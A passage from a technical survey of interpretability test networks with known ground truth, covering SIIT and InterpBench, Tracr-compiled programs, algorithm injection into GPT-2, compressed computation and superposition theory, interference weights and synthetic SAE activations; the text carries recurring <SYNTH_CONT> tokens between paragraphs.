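If the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, every term in it must be zero, because the loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative. The high-level model is then a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that swapping a variable in the model always has the same result as swapping its aligned part in the network. In practice there are too many pairs to test, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

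Training can impose a structure that a network wouldn't otherwise learn. In one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. On combinations left out of the training data, an ordinarily trained network had 0% accuracy and 21% IIA, while a network trained with IIT had 94% accuracy and 95% IIA. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, extra training examples alone produced perfect accuracy but very low IIA, so accuracy again did not reveal how the network computed its answers.

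Whether training succeeds can also depend on where the circuit is placed in the network. In the digit task, the team had to align each digit's variable with the part of an early layer directly above that digit, and layers closer to the output didn't work.

### Work done outside the circuit

IIT never intervenes on the parts of the network that the alignment leaves out. Gupta and colleagues show the resulting gap with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them aligned. They describe a case in which the network is always right and the aligned node passes every swap, yet the other two nodes affect the output. These values would fit that description:

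- aligned node: A = 3x
- unaligned nodes: B = x + 1 and C = 1 − x
- output: A + B + C = 3x + 2

Suppose the base input is x = 1, for which the correct output is 5, and the source input is x = 5. Swapping A gives 15 + 2 + 0 = 17, which matches the program's output when 3x comes from the source, so IIT does not penalize the network. But swapping B gives 3 + 6 + 0 = 9 instead of 5. The two unaligned nodes together supply the "+ 2", and each also carries information about x that the other cancels. A circuit discovery method that correctly returned B for this network would therefore be scored as wrong against the answer key.

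Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed to close this gap, adds swaps of unaligned nodes. It uses three losses:

- The IIT loss swaps an aligned node and compares the output with the high-level model's output under the same swap.
- The strictness loss swaps an unaligned node and compares the output with the correct answer for the base input.
- The behaviour loss swaps nothing and compares the output with the correct answer.

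The strictness loss penalises any change in the output caused by swapping a node outside the circuit. In the example, swapping B shifts the output by 4, the difference between source and base, so a squared-error loss would be 16. The penalty is zero for every pair of inputs only if B stops depending on x.

It does not force B to stop contributing. With B = 1 and C = 1, the network still computes 3x + 2, and both nodes pass every swap even though together they supply the "+ 2". Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that unaligned nodes can contribute constants, and that these nodes need to be constant only on the inputs the task uses. Setting such a node to zero can therefore change the answer.

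The original algorithm swaps one unaligned node at a time, so the untouched nodes can compensate for the altered one (backup behaviour). For the later networks in their collection, the team picked each unaligned node with probability one half and swapped all the chosen ones together. Always swapping every unaligned node would have been worse, because B and C in the example still cancel if both take their values from the same source.

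### Building InterpBench

InterpBench contains 85 networks that each had a Tracr network as the high-level model, and one for indirect object identification. In the 85, the aligned parts are whole attention heads and MLP layers. Tracr usually produces one or two heads per layer, but Gupta and colleagues gave the new networks up to four so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. They halved the dimension of each head, made the residual stream as wide as a layer's heads combined, and made the MLP layers four times as wide as the stream. Each Tracr head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network. In the InterpBench version of frac_prevs, the circuit consists of the MLP layer in the first block and one head in the second, and every other head and MLP layer should have no effect.

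For each task, the team drew between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs, plus a validation set a fifth as large, and ran the Tracr network on them to get the correct outputs. Training usually took between one and eight hours on one graphics processor.

Training of each of the 16 networks evaluated in detail stopped when the network reached 100% in validation on both IIA and strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), the share of swaps of unaligned nodes that leave the output unchanged. The 69 networks added later were trained on a single loss, the sum of the three losses, and ended with an IIA of at least 99.9% and an SIIA of at least 99.6%.

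In tests of different weights for the strictness loss, a low weight reduced SIIA and a high one reduced IIA. The best setting was usually about half the weight of the other losses. The random starting values barely affected the outcome for some tasks but changed it by several percentage points for others.

The network for indirect object identification follows a hand-written circuit, simplified from the one researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2 small. One node finds the position of a repeated name, the next fetches the name at that position, and the last raises the probability of every name except that one. Each node corresponds to an entire layer of a six-layer network with four heads per layer, so the ground truth doesn't distinguish between the heads in a layer.

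Such networks can take a lot of compute to train for their size. For *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, researchers used the three SIIT losses to train a network of the same dimensions on the same task. They had to search for suitable loss weights, and the final run took 70 hours on one H100, a high-end processor, even though the network's residual stream is only 64 numbers wide.

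### Where the programs came from

Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 write 26 of the 85 RASP programs and took the other 59 from *TracrBench*. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs and their compiled networks, collected because writing RASP by hand was slow enough to discourage people from using Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 49 of those programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72. The best language model of the time solved only 57 of 101 test problems in RASP within five attempts each, mostly the easy ones, but solved 96% of the same problems in Python.

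A program had to pass five checks to count as correct:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the same answers as a hand-written Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator.
4. It compiles into weights.
5. The compiled network gives the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs.

Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their compiled networks for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. They argue that a method that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones, but a method that works on trained networks should also work on compiled ones, so failure on compiled networks is evidence against a method. Lindner and colleagues had been less sure, because a good method might fail the test if it relies on some property of real networks that compiled ones lack. Retraining the programs with SIIT weakens this objection because it gives them weights much closer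 to those of ordinary networks.

The circuits are small. Khan and colleagues, who labelled the components of 84 InterpBench circuits, counted 163 components in total, or 1.94 per circuit, and the largest circuit had 10. Of these components, 120 are MLP layers and 43 are attention heads. Many of the programs from TracrBench apply one function to each number in a list, such as squaring it or taking its hyperbolic cosine, and a single MLP layer can do that. (Gupta and colleagues' lists include one program, which removes consecutive duplicates, twice. That would explain why Khan and colleagues found 84 program-based networks and not 85.)

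SIIT also fails on many programs. To get more networks with known circuits, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 further TracrBench programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. Only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check that the network reproduced the program's behaviour. InterpBench may therefore over-represent algorithms that suit this kind of training, and it's unclear whether ordinary training tends to find those algorithms too.

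### Measuring what each node does

Gupta and colleagues compared the 16 main networks with their Tracr originals and with networks trained by IIT alone to test whether SIIT had confined the computation to the circuit. The IIT networks had the same set-up, but with the strictness loss weight set to zero. For each node, the team measured the node effect, which is how often the network gives a wrong answer for the base input when the node's value is replaced with its value on a source input. For numerical tasks, an answer counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more.

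In the IIT networks, nodes outside the circuit often had large effects, so the gap in the 3x + 2 example also appears in practice. In the SIIT networks, as in the Tracr ones, such nodes had almost no effect. In 12 of the 16 SIIT networks, no node outside the circuit had an effect of 0.01 or more. The table includes the four exceptions and, for comparison, two networks where no outside node reached that level.

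| Task | Effects of nodes in the circuit | Largest effect outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (frac_prevs) | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Extract the unique tokens | 0.13 to 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Copy the input | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.48 to 1.00 | 0.001 |

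The 0.09 for frac_prevs is odd, because that network had reached an SIIA of 100% in validation. Evidently, a network can meet the stopping rule and still have small leaks on other data.

A circuit node can have a low effect even if training succeeded, because the corresponding Tracr component may also rarely change the answer, and IIT rewards matching that component. But in the network that copies its input, at least one circuit node has an effect of 0.00. A discovery method that left this node out would score worse against the official circuit, even though the test can't detect any loss.

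Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with a finer measure of how far a swap moves the output probabilities away from the correct answer. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means as much movement as running the network on the source input would cause. The Tracr and SIIT networks again showed a clear separation between nodes inside and outside the circuit, but most of the IIT networks didn't.

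For contrast, they measured node effects in GPT-2 small, using the published circuit for indirect object identification. They left out the first MLP layer, which has an effect of 0.999 but which the circuit's discoverers hadn't studied. The average effect was 0.028 inside the circuit and 0.009 outside it. Some nodes outside had larger effects than some inside, so no threshold on this measure would recover the circuit, whereas in most of the SIIT networks almost any threshold would.

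These results support the claim that, on inputs from the task, swapping a node's value between inputs changes the answer if the node is in the circuit, with rare exceptions, and hardly ever does if it isn't. They don't show how each node works. Training constrains an attention head only as a whole, so the head might do what is required by selecting positions, by copying particular information from them, or both. The interventions are also the same kind used in training, and the results from zero ablation are less clear.

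### Many networks from one program

SIIT can also produce several different networks that implement the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used it this way to test a method for determining whether two networks work alike without first explaining either of them. The networks' task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for this task, four that sort the list and then check it and two that look for repeated numbers.

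They compiled each program with Tracr and then trained 100 randomly initialized networks to match it under interventions. The networks had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads, and residual streams 32 to 2,048 numbers wide. All 600 networks answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

That accuracy alone doesn't show that each network follows its program, since all six programs give the same answers. The evidence that they do comes from the training objective and from Sun and Toneva's comparison of the networks' activations. Their measure of similarity was high for networks trained on the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and 0.01 between sorting programs and the other two. This pattern would be hard to explain if training had erased the differences between the algorithms. It is weaker evidence that any one network follows every step of its program, and Sun and Toneva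 treat a match under interventions as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

### Distilling a program into a language model

All of these networks do one small task and nothing else. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, instead put a known algorithm into a network that already does something else, GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. They compiled a RASP program with Tracr and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same task with a sum of three losses:

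L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL

L_CE is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the task. L_KL penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary web text, so that it keeps its general abilities. L_ALG ties the model to the program. A linear map, which is trained along with the model, translates GPT-2's residual stream into the smaller stream of the compiled network. After each layer i of the compiled network, the loss compares the two:

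L_ALG = average over layers of 1 − cos(translated stream after layer i, compiled stream after layer i)

The model could satisfy this loss by writing the program's variables into its stream and then not using them. To discourage that, Vergara-Browne and Soto altered the stream during training at the last layer that L_ALG covers. They kept the part that the linear map reads and replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another example, so only the part that holds the program's variables carried information about the current input.

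They did this for three tasks: adding two numbers, counting the "x"s in a string, and checking brackets. In the bracket task, each type of bracket has to balance on its own, but different types may overlap, so "[(])" is correct. GPT-2 could do almost none of these tasks before training. Afterwards it scored 95.0% on addition, 99.2% on counting and 99.9% on brackets, and its predictions on unrelated text were nearly as good as before. Fine-tuning without the program gave slightly higher scores on all three tasks.

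With the linear map, researchers can read the program's variables, under their original names, from GPT-2's activations at each token. To test whether the model uses these variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the directions that hold the answer in the bracket task. This did considerably more damage than equal noise in random directions. The result shows that these directions matter, but an interchange intervention would have been a stronger test.

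Inputs unlike the training data are a harder test. The table shows the accuracy of the injected model and of an ordinarily fine-tuned model on these inputs, and whether the compiled program can handle them.

| Test | Program handles it | Injected | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, with the last one missing | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, with a fourth type added | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
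| Addition, with a carry through every digit | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting, with nothing but "x" | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, with each "y" changed to "z" | yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |

A model that ran the counting program would ignore the change from "y" to "z", because the program only looks for "x". The injected model fails almost completely. The bracket model does much better, but its behaviour also departs from its program. It succeeds with a fourth type of bracket that the program has no variables for. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data.

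Even on familiar inputs, the method provides a different kind of ground truth from InterpBench. L_ALG specifies which variables should be readable after each layer, but not which of the model's hundreds of attention heads should compute them, and no strictness loss penalises contributions from other heads. Vergara-Browne and Soto propose the method for benchmarking circuit discovery, but it currently provides no list of correct components to compare with a discovered circuit. It is better suited to testing whether an interpretability method can find known variables in a language model's activations. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that future versions also distil the compiled network's causal structure, as IIT does.

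## Making several computations share the same neurons

Gupta and colleagues think networks with known circuits would be a good test for SAEs, which should recover the values a circuit's parts compute. They left that test out because InterpBench's one-task networks have too few features to show superposition. One remedy is to train several circuits into one network and run them through the same neurons, and a more ambitious one is to make a layer compute more functions than it has neurons. Researchers have tried both, but nobody has checked whether the first produced shared neurons, and the best-known example of the second turned out not to be a real instance of it.

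### Several circuits through one MLP layer

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, designed circuits by hand for four tasks:

- decide, at each position, whether the brackets so far balance
- decide whether there are more opening than closing brackets so far
- blank out any letter that repeats the one before it, so that "aabcca" becomes "a_bc_a"
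- blank out any letter that has appeared before, so that "aabccabc" becomes "a_bc____"

The circuit for balanced brackets keeps a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. It then checks that the total never drops below zero and that it ends at zero. If the training data were random strings, almost none would balance, and a network could score about 99% by always answering no. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore included many strings that pass one check and fail the other. These strings also made it more likely that an intervention on one check would change the answer.

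They first trained circuits into separate transformers with SIIT, to check that a transformer could carry them out, and then combined several tasks in one network. Every input to the combined network starts with an extra token that identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits use separate attention heads but share the same MLP layers. Swapping the task token between inputs could make the network check for brackets in a string of letters, so in such cases the program replaced each token outside the new task's vocabulary with a random one from it.

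Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed SIIT itself. The original procedure updates the weights three times per batch, once for each of its three losses, and Gupta's team had found that a single update on the sum worked less well. Anders and Garriga-Alonso got the same result, which troubled them because it suggested that training was optimising for three separate targets in turn. They suspected the optimiser, Adam, which scales each step using a running average of past squared gradients. The setting β₂ determines how many past steps that average effectively covers, roughly 1,000 at the usual value of 0.999 and roughly 10 at 0.9. Training on the summed loss converged when they set β₂ to 0.9.

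The other changes were smaller. They swapped random subsets of the unused nodes, as in the later InterpBench networks, and lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0002 during training, whereas Gupta's team had kept it fixed. They reduced the weight on ordinary accuracy from 1 to 0.4, the same as the weight on the strictness loss, so that matching the circuit counted most. In validation, they tested every node of the circuit instead of one per batch.

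Building the networks took up all of Anders and Garriga-Alonso's time, so they did not train an SAE on them or check whether the neurons in the shared layers became polysemantic. They describe the result as "hopefully polysemantic", and no follow-up seems to have tested this.

Such a network might not show much superposition. Only one task runs on any input, and this sparsity lets features share dimensions with little interference, but a few small tasks may not have enough variables to fill an MLP layer. Each task can then have its own neurons in the shared layer. Even a neuron that responds in both bracket tasks might not be polysemantic, because both tasks can be solved from the same running total and the neuron could simply represent that total. Anders and Garriga-Alonso could have forced the variables to overlap by assigning them to chosen directions in the layer, but they wanted polysemantic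 neurons to arise from training. They also ask whether the SAE or the circuit would be to blame if an SAE failed on such a network.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes more recent test networks that avoid shared neurons. They are language models, trained on ordinary text, in which a fixed number of MLP neurons fire at a time. The layer's output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each firing neuron, and checks showed that the neurons have single, readable meanings. In one example, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce a prediction with a faithfulness of 0.95. Researchers can use these models to compare SAEs with known units on real language. The models are less suited to testing whether a tool can separate functions that share a neuron, because training has already put those functions in different neurons.

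### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network that appeared to do the more ambitious thing. It receives 100 numbers, most of them zero on any given input and the rest drawn from between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ it should output

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

A fixed random matrix, W_E, maps each input to its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the transpose of W_E reads the outputs back. One MLP layer with 50 neurons sits between the two matrices. The residual stream already carries each xᵢ to the output, so the MLP layer only has to add the 100 ReLU terms to it.

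The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this solution. It treated all 100 inputs about equally, with several neurons working on each function and each neuron working on several functions. Its outputs weren't exact. For an input of 1, it gave about 1.6 instead of 2.

Braun and colleagues called this phenomenon compressed computation because they couldn't settle whether it was computation in superposition. Superposition normally depends on sparse inputs, and they suspected that their network's solution depended on sparsity less than it should.

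They needed such a network to test parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights rather than its activations, as an SAE does. Their method looks for components, each the size of the full set of weights, that add up to the original weights. Only a few components should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A neuron-by-neuron description would be accurate but would mix many functions together. Standard matrix factorisations can't separate all the functions either, because a matrix feeding 50 neurons has at most 50 independent parts. A method that returned 100 components, one for each function, would achieve a separation that neither of these approaches can.

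Braun and colleagues gave the method room for 130 components, because some always become inactive during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. They then switched off half the components at random. The output hardly changed if they left on the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they switched those off too. Some components also partly handled a second function. The team got similar but less clean results on a network with two layers of 25 neurons each.

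The network then became a standard test. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applied a newer method to it and reached a different conclusion from the first analysis about part of the network's structure. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) used it to show that a method can look for a few chosen mechanisms at a time. Given inputs 5, 10 and 15, the method recovered the three matching components in about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition. In all of this work, the expected answer of 100 mechanisms came from the training task, not from mechanisms deliberately built into the network, so there was no independent answer against which to check conflicting results.

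### Where the advantage came from

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low error to the residual stream. The argument begins with some algebra. The network's output is

W_EᵀW_E x + MLP(x)

If the 100 input directions were exactly perpendicular, W_EᵀW_E would be the identity matrix I and the first term would be x. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so the stream returns x plus a little of every other input. Write the discrepancy as M = I − W_EᵀW_E. The output is then x − Mx + MLP(x), the target is x + ReLU(x), and the MLP layer has to make up the difference:

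MLP(x) = ReLU(x) + Mx

The network with a residual stream is therefore equivalent to a plain MLP layer trained on a different task from the one its designers intended. The layer has to compute 100 ReLUs and also a linear mixture of all the inputs. Each off-diagonal entry of M is small, typically around 0.03 for random directions in 1,000 dimensions, but each input has 99 of them. When one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the squares of its 99 entries add up to about 0.1.

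The baseline for comparison is the obvious solution on the task without mixing. An ignored input that is active has a value drawn evenly from −1 to 1. Half the time it is negative, its ReLU is 0, and ignoring it costs nothing. Averaged over all values, the squared error is

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

Half of the functions have this error and half have none, so the average error is 0.0833 per active input. A network that computed the equivalent of more than 50 ReLU functions should have an average error below 0.0833 when M is zero.

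Bhagat and colleagues trained the plain layer with different versions of the mixing matrix M. They reproduced the original results with the M that comes from the random embedding, and a random M with entries of about 0.02 also worked. With M set to zero, the network failed to beat the naive error of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on the clean task, its error went straight back to the naive level. This suggests that mixing does more than guide training towards a solution that would then work without it.

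The amount of mixing also matters. The error fell as the entries of M grew from zero to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. That value is close to the amount of mixing that the 1,000-dimensional stream happens to produce.

The weights support the same conclusion. M has 100 perpendicular directions along which it only stretches, shrinks or flips a vector (its eigenvectors), and about half have positive stretch factors. The 50 neurons read from and write to the space spanned by the top 50 directions and mostly ignore the others. If the network were organised around the ReLUs, there would be no reason for its neurons to line up with an accidental property of the embedding.

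Bhagat and colleagues also built a solution without training. They factorised M into two matrices, one with no negative entries, and used the factors as the layer's weights. The solution's error was below the naive error over a range of mixing sizes, and it rose and fell with the mixing in much the same way as the trained network's. But the trained network always had a lower error, and its weights were sparser. So the mixing explains why there is an advantage, but how the trained network gets all of it is still unknown, which is presumably why the paper's title says "probably".

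Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single training runs and have no error bars. The central result has since held up in a repeat with ten random starts, where networks without the mixing learned only half of the functions.

This problem somewhat weakens the network as a test of parameter decomposition. Each input still passes through several shared neurons, so the network remains a fair test of whether a method can separate overlapping weights. The speed-up from targeting three inputs also doesn't depend on how the network gets its low error. But success on this network can't show that a method can handle computation in superposition, and a list of 100 separate ReLUs is a doubtful ground truth for a layer whose weights largely follow M.

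### A loss that makes sharing pay

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the experiment in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had worked on both the original network and the rebuttal. The two researchers removed the residual stream, so that the target was exactly the 100 ReLUs, and trained the network on the average fourth power of the errors instead of the usual average square.

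A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose a network can either get one function right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and about 1.13 in the second, so squared error favours computing only one function accurately. The fourth powers of the errors add up to 1 and about 0.63, so the new loss favours approximating both.

As this suggests, training with squared error produced a network that computed half the functions perfectly and ignored the other half. With the fourth power of the error, all 100 functions had nearly the same error, and the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

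Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out most of how the network does this. Each input has a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. An input connects to the neurons in its codeword with a weight of about 0.34 and to all the others with a weight of about −0.02. When a positive input is the only active input, the neurons in its codeword activate and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The output weights mostly just invert the input weights, so the codeword produces a value at the right output. Because codewords overlap, each active input also leaks into other outputs. The network limits this leakage by scaling everything down, so its outputs are about 81% of what they should be.

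To check that the codewords identify the inputs, they took the activations one input produced and placed them on another input's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was then the one for the second input. They also replaced the learned weights with a formula containing three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The formula's loss was within 13% of the original network's when it used that network's codewords, and within 12% when it used codewords they had designed to overlap as little as possible.

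The designed version may be more useful for testing. The explanation of the trained network comes from reverse engineering and is incomplete. For example, it doesn't account for why the weights inside a codeword vary as they do. In the designed version, a researcher picks the codewords and so knows the answer from the start, though the network is slightly less accurate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network to test parameter decomposition and other methods. The network is still a single layer doing an artificial task. Language models also aren't trained on fourth powers, so the result shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but not that ordinary training does.

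### Networks designed on paper

Theorists had already shown that computation in superposition is possible by constructing weights that perform it. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider m true-or-false features, at most s of which are true at once. The task, called universal AND, is to compute for every pair of features whether both are true. One neuron can handle one pair, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if a and b are both 1. But using a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

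Their layer uses far fewer neurons for large m. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has an offset of −1, so it fires when at least two of its features are true. To read "A and B", one averages the neurons that connect to both A and B. Suppose there are four of these, and the fourth also happens to connect to C:

| True features | Outputs of the four neurons | Average | Correct answer |
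|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

The error comes from neurons that connect to a third true feature, and averaging over more neurons dilutes it. In a layer of d neurons, Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to each feature with probability (log² m)/√d. About log⁴ m neurons then serve any given pair, and only a small fraction of these also connect to a given third feature. For a fixed s, the error in any answer is at most of the order of

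(log⁴ m)/√d

To keep every error below ε, the layer needs a width of the order of (log⁸ m)/ε². If the features arrive in superposition themselves, the requirement is about √m/ε², leaving out logarithms. (The abstract gives a weaker figure of m^(2/3).)

These results apply to very large m. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. Taken literally, the formula would then require 2.5 trillion neurons for an error of 0.1, five times as many as using one neuron per pair. The construction shows that sharing needs fewer neurons once m is large enough, but it can't be used to choose the size of a test network.

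In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower bound on the number of neurons needed. For a broad class of tasks, including pairwise ANDs, computing m′ output features requires at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. They also give a construction that nearly achieves this bound. Storing m′ features without computing them can take as few as log m′ dimensions, so a layer can store far more features than it can compute.

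The two results don't conflict, because they concern different tasks. Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair of m features, about m²/2 outputs, with fewer neurons than the bound would allow for that many outputs, but this universal AND is one fixed task. Adler and Shavit require an architecture that can compute any chosen list of ANDs in any order, depending on how its weights are set, so the weights must hold enough information to specify the list.

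Gradient descent sometimes finds something like these designs in networks of one or two layers, though no theorem establishes when it will. The codewords that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found closely resemble the random connections of Hänni and colleagues, although one network handles continuous numbers and the other true-or-false features. *Compressed Computation* (2025), whose title begins with the same words as the rebuttal's, describes a network trained on universal AND. Training produced dense circuits, and the network came nowhere near the limits of Adler and Shavit, partly because it had more parameters than it needed. Shi and colleagues also cite later work in which Adler and others recognised designed routing patterns in small networks trained on AND formulas.

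Hänni and colleagues proved that in a wide enough untrained layer with random weights, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of input features. These ANDs are a by-product of the random weights, and no later layer uses them. This complicates testing. If an interpretability method reports such an AND as a feature of a test network, the information is present, but the network may not compute with it. An answer key that lists only which features can be read out wouldn't expose this mistake.

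### Errors that begin in the second layer

All the trained examples so far compute their functions in a single step. In 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel sketched a more general scheme in which one large network runs many small ones in superposition. Their error calculation was wrong for several layers, because the errors grew too fast from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) gives a repaired version of the scheme.

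They start with T small networks, each d neurons wide, and a large network D neurons wide that is too narrow to give each of them its own neurons. At most z of the small networks are active on any input. Each small neuron is copied onto several large ones, and the copies are averaged when read. The allocation ensures that no two circuits overlap in more than one neuron for each small neuron, which limits how much any one circuit can disturb another. The typical error is small if

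√(zTd²/D²)

is small. Asking for small errors on every circuit and every input is stricter, and limits the number of circuits to about

T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

leaving out logarithms. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 2, this comes to 2,500 circuits, against 100 if each had neurons of its own. Since Td² is the number of weights per layer in all the small networks together, the limit also means that the small networks can't contain more weights than the large one.

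The most important lesson for test networks is that the largest errors appear from the second layer on. An active circuit leaks a little signal into inactive circuits that share its neurons. The inactive circuits' weights are still in the network, so the next layer processes the leaked signal and passes some of it back to the active circuits as noise. This can't happen in the first layer, where the designer (or training) can arrange the inputs so that no error arises. A network with one computing layer, like the two with 50 neurons, therefore never has to learn to suppress these errors.

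Hänni and colleagues deal with the same problem by adding a correction layer after every computing layer to push slightly wrong values back towards 0 or 1. For all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs, a network with these layers can imitate a circuit of true-or-false operations that is m features wide, using about m^(2/3)s² neurons per layer and twice the circuit's depth.

Working examples are still small and hand-made. *Rotations in Superposition* describes one in which each circuit has a signal, spread over six pairs of neurons, that indicates whether the circuit is active. Copying the signal to more pairs would have averaged out more noise, but in a network of that size, some circuits would then have had to share more than one neuron. The scheme also relies on conditions that a trained network may not meet, such as inactive circuits being unaffected by small disturbances. Linsefors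 found that details like these took considerable work to get right when coding an example by hand.

### Interference weights

Shared neurons also affect the connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, treats the toy model of superposition as a simple circuit that copies each feature to itself. The effective weight from one feature to another is then an entry of WᵀW. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two. The three weights of 1 copy the features, while the six weights of −0.5 are interference weights, which exist only because the feature directions overlap.

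Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. One compares each weight with the value it would have if every feature had its own dimension and counts the difference as interference. The other sets a single effective weight to zero and measures the change in loss, treating the weight as useful if the loss rises. In the three-feature example, removing the weights of −0.5 would improve the output, because two features that are active together would no longer halve each other's outputs.

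In a trained model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, real and interference weights were fairly easy to tell apart by comparing the model with a second copy trained from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

That model was too easy because its real and interference weights did not overlap in size. In an earlier study of a small language model, Anthropic researchers had seen features whose real and interference weights did overlap, so ignoring small weights would lose real ones. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with a random set of connections, ReLU(Ax + v), and squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions. This produced the overlap, but only after the team tuned the connections, and some of the resemblance to language models disappeared when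 they trained the networks to convergence.

Testing every weight by its effect on the loss takes too much compute in a large model, where the number of possible connections is the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues used the toy model to compare the full test with four substitutes that take less compute: the size of the weight, its average effect, a version of that effect that counts influence on strong features more, and how often the weight has any effect. The substitutes looked more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect they kept than by how many of the real weights they found. The team asks readers to treat all of this as preliminary and to have low confidence in it.

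Interference weights make it harder to write an answer key for a network with superposition. They change the network's output but aren't part of the algorithm it was trained to carry out, so whoever writes the key has to decide whether a method that reports one is correct or mistaken. This problem doesn't arise in a compiled network, where every variable has its own dimensions.

Olah and colleagues add an example that is also relevant to parameter decomposition, which assumes that a network's weights are a sum of parts, one for each mechanism. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each mechanism contributed its own 2, the sum would be 4, and if each contributed 1, neither would double anything alone. So even if the builder knows exactly which two functions the network computes, there is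 no way to divide the weight between them.

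## Synthetic activations built from known features

An SAE is trained only on activation vectors, so a researcher who only wants to test SAEs can skip the network and build the vectors by summing known feature directions. Interference weights are not a problem because there are no weights to explain. The ground truth includes every feature's direction and, for each vector, which features are active and how strongly.

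Many SAE designers had already tested their ideas on synthetic activations, but each used a different set-up, sometimes with fewer than ten independent features. SynthSAEBench provides a shared set-up with 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built it because the usual scores for language-model SAEs are so noisy that a new design can look better when it isn't. One H100 generates about 300,000 activation vectors a second, and training an SAE on 200 million takes 15 to 20 minutes.

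### How the generator makes a vector

Each vector is a sum of directions:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, and b is a small fixed offset. On any one vector nearly all the strengths are zero. The generator chooses the directions once and then draws new strengths for every vector:

1. It draws 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and nudges them slightly apart. Random directions in so many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. A feature's closest neighbour has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, which is an angle of 81 degrees.
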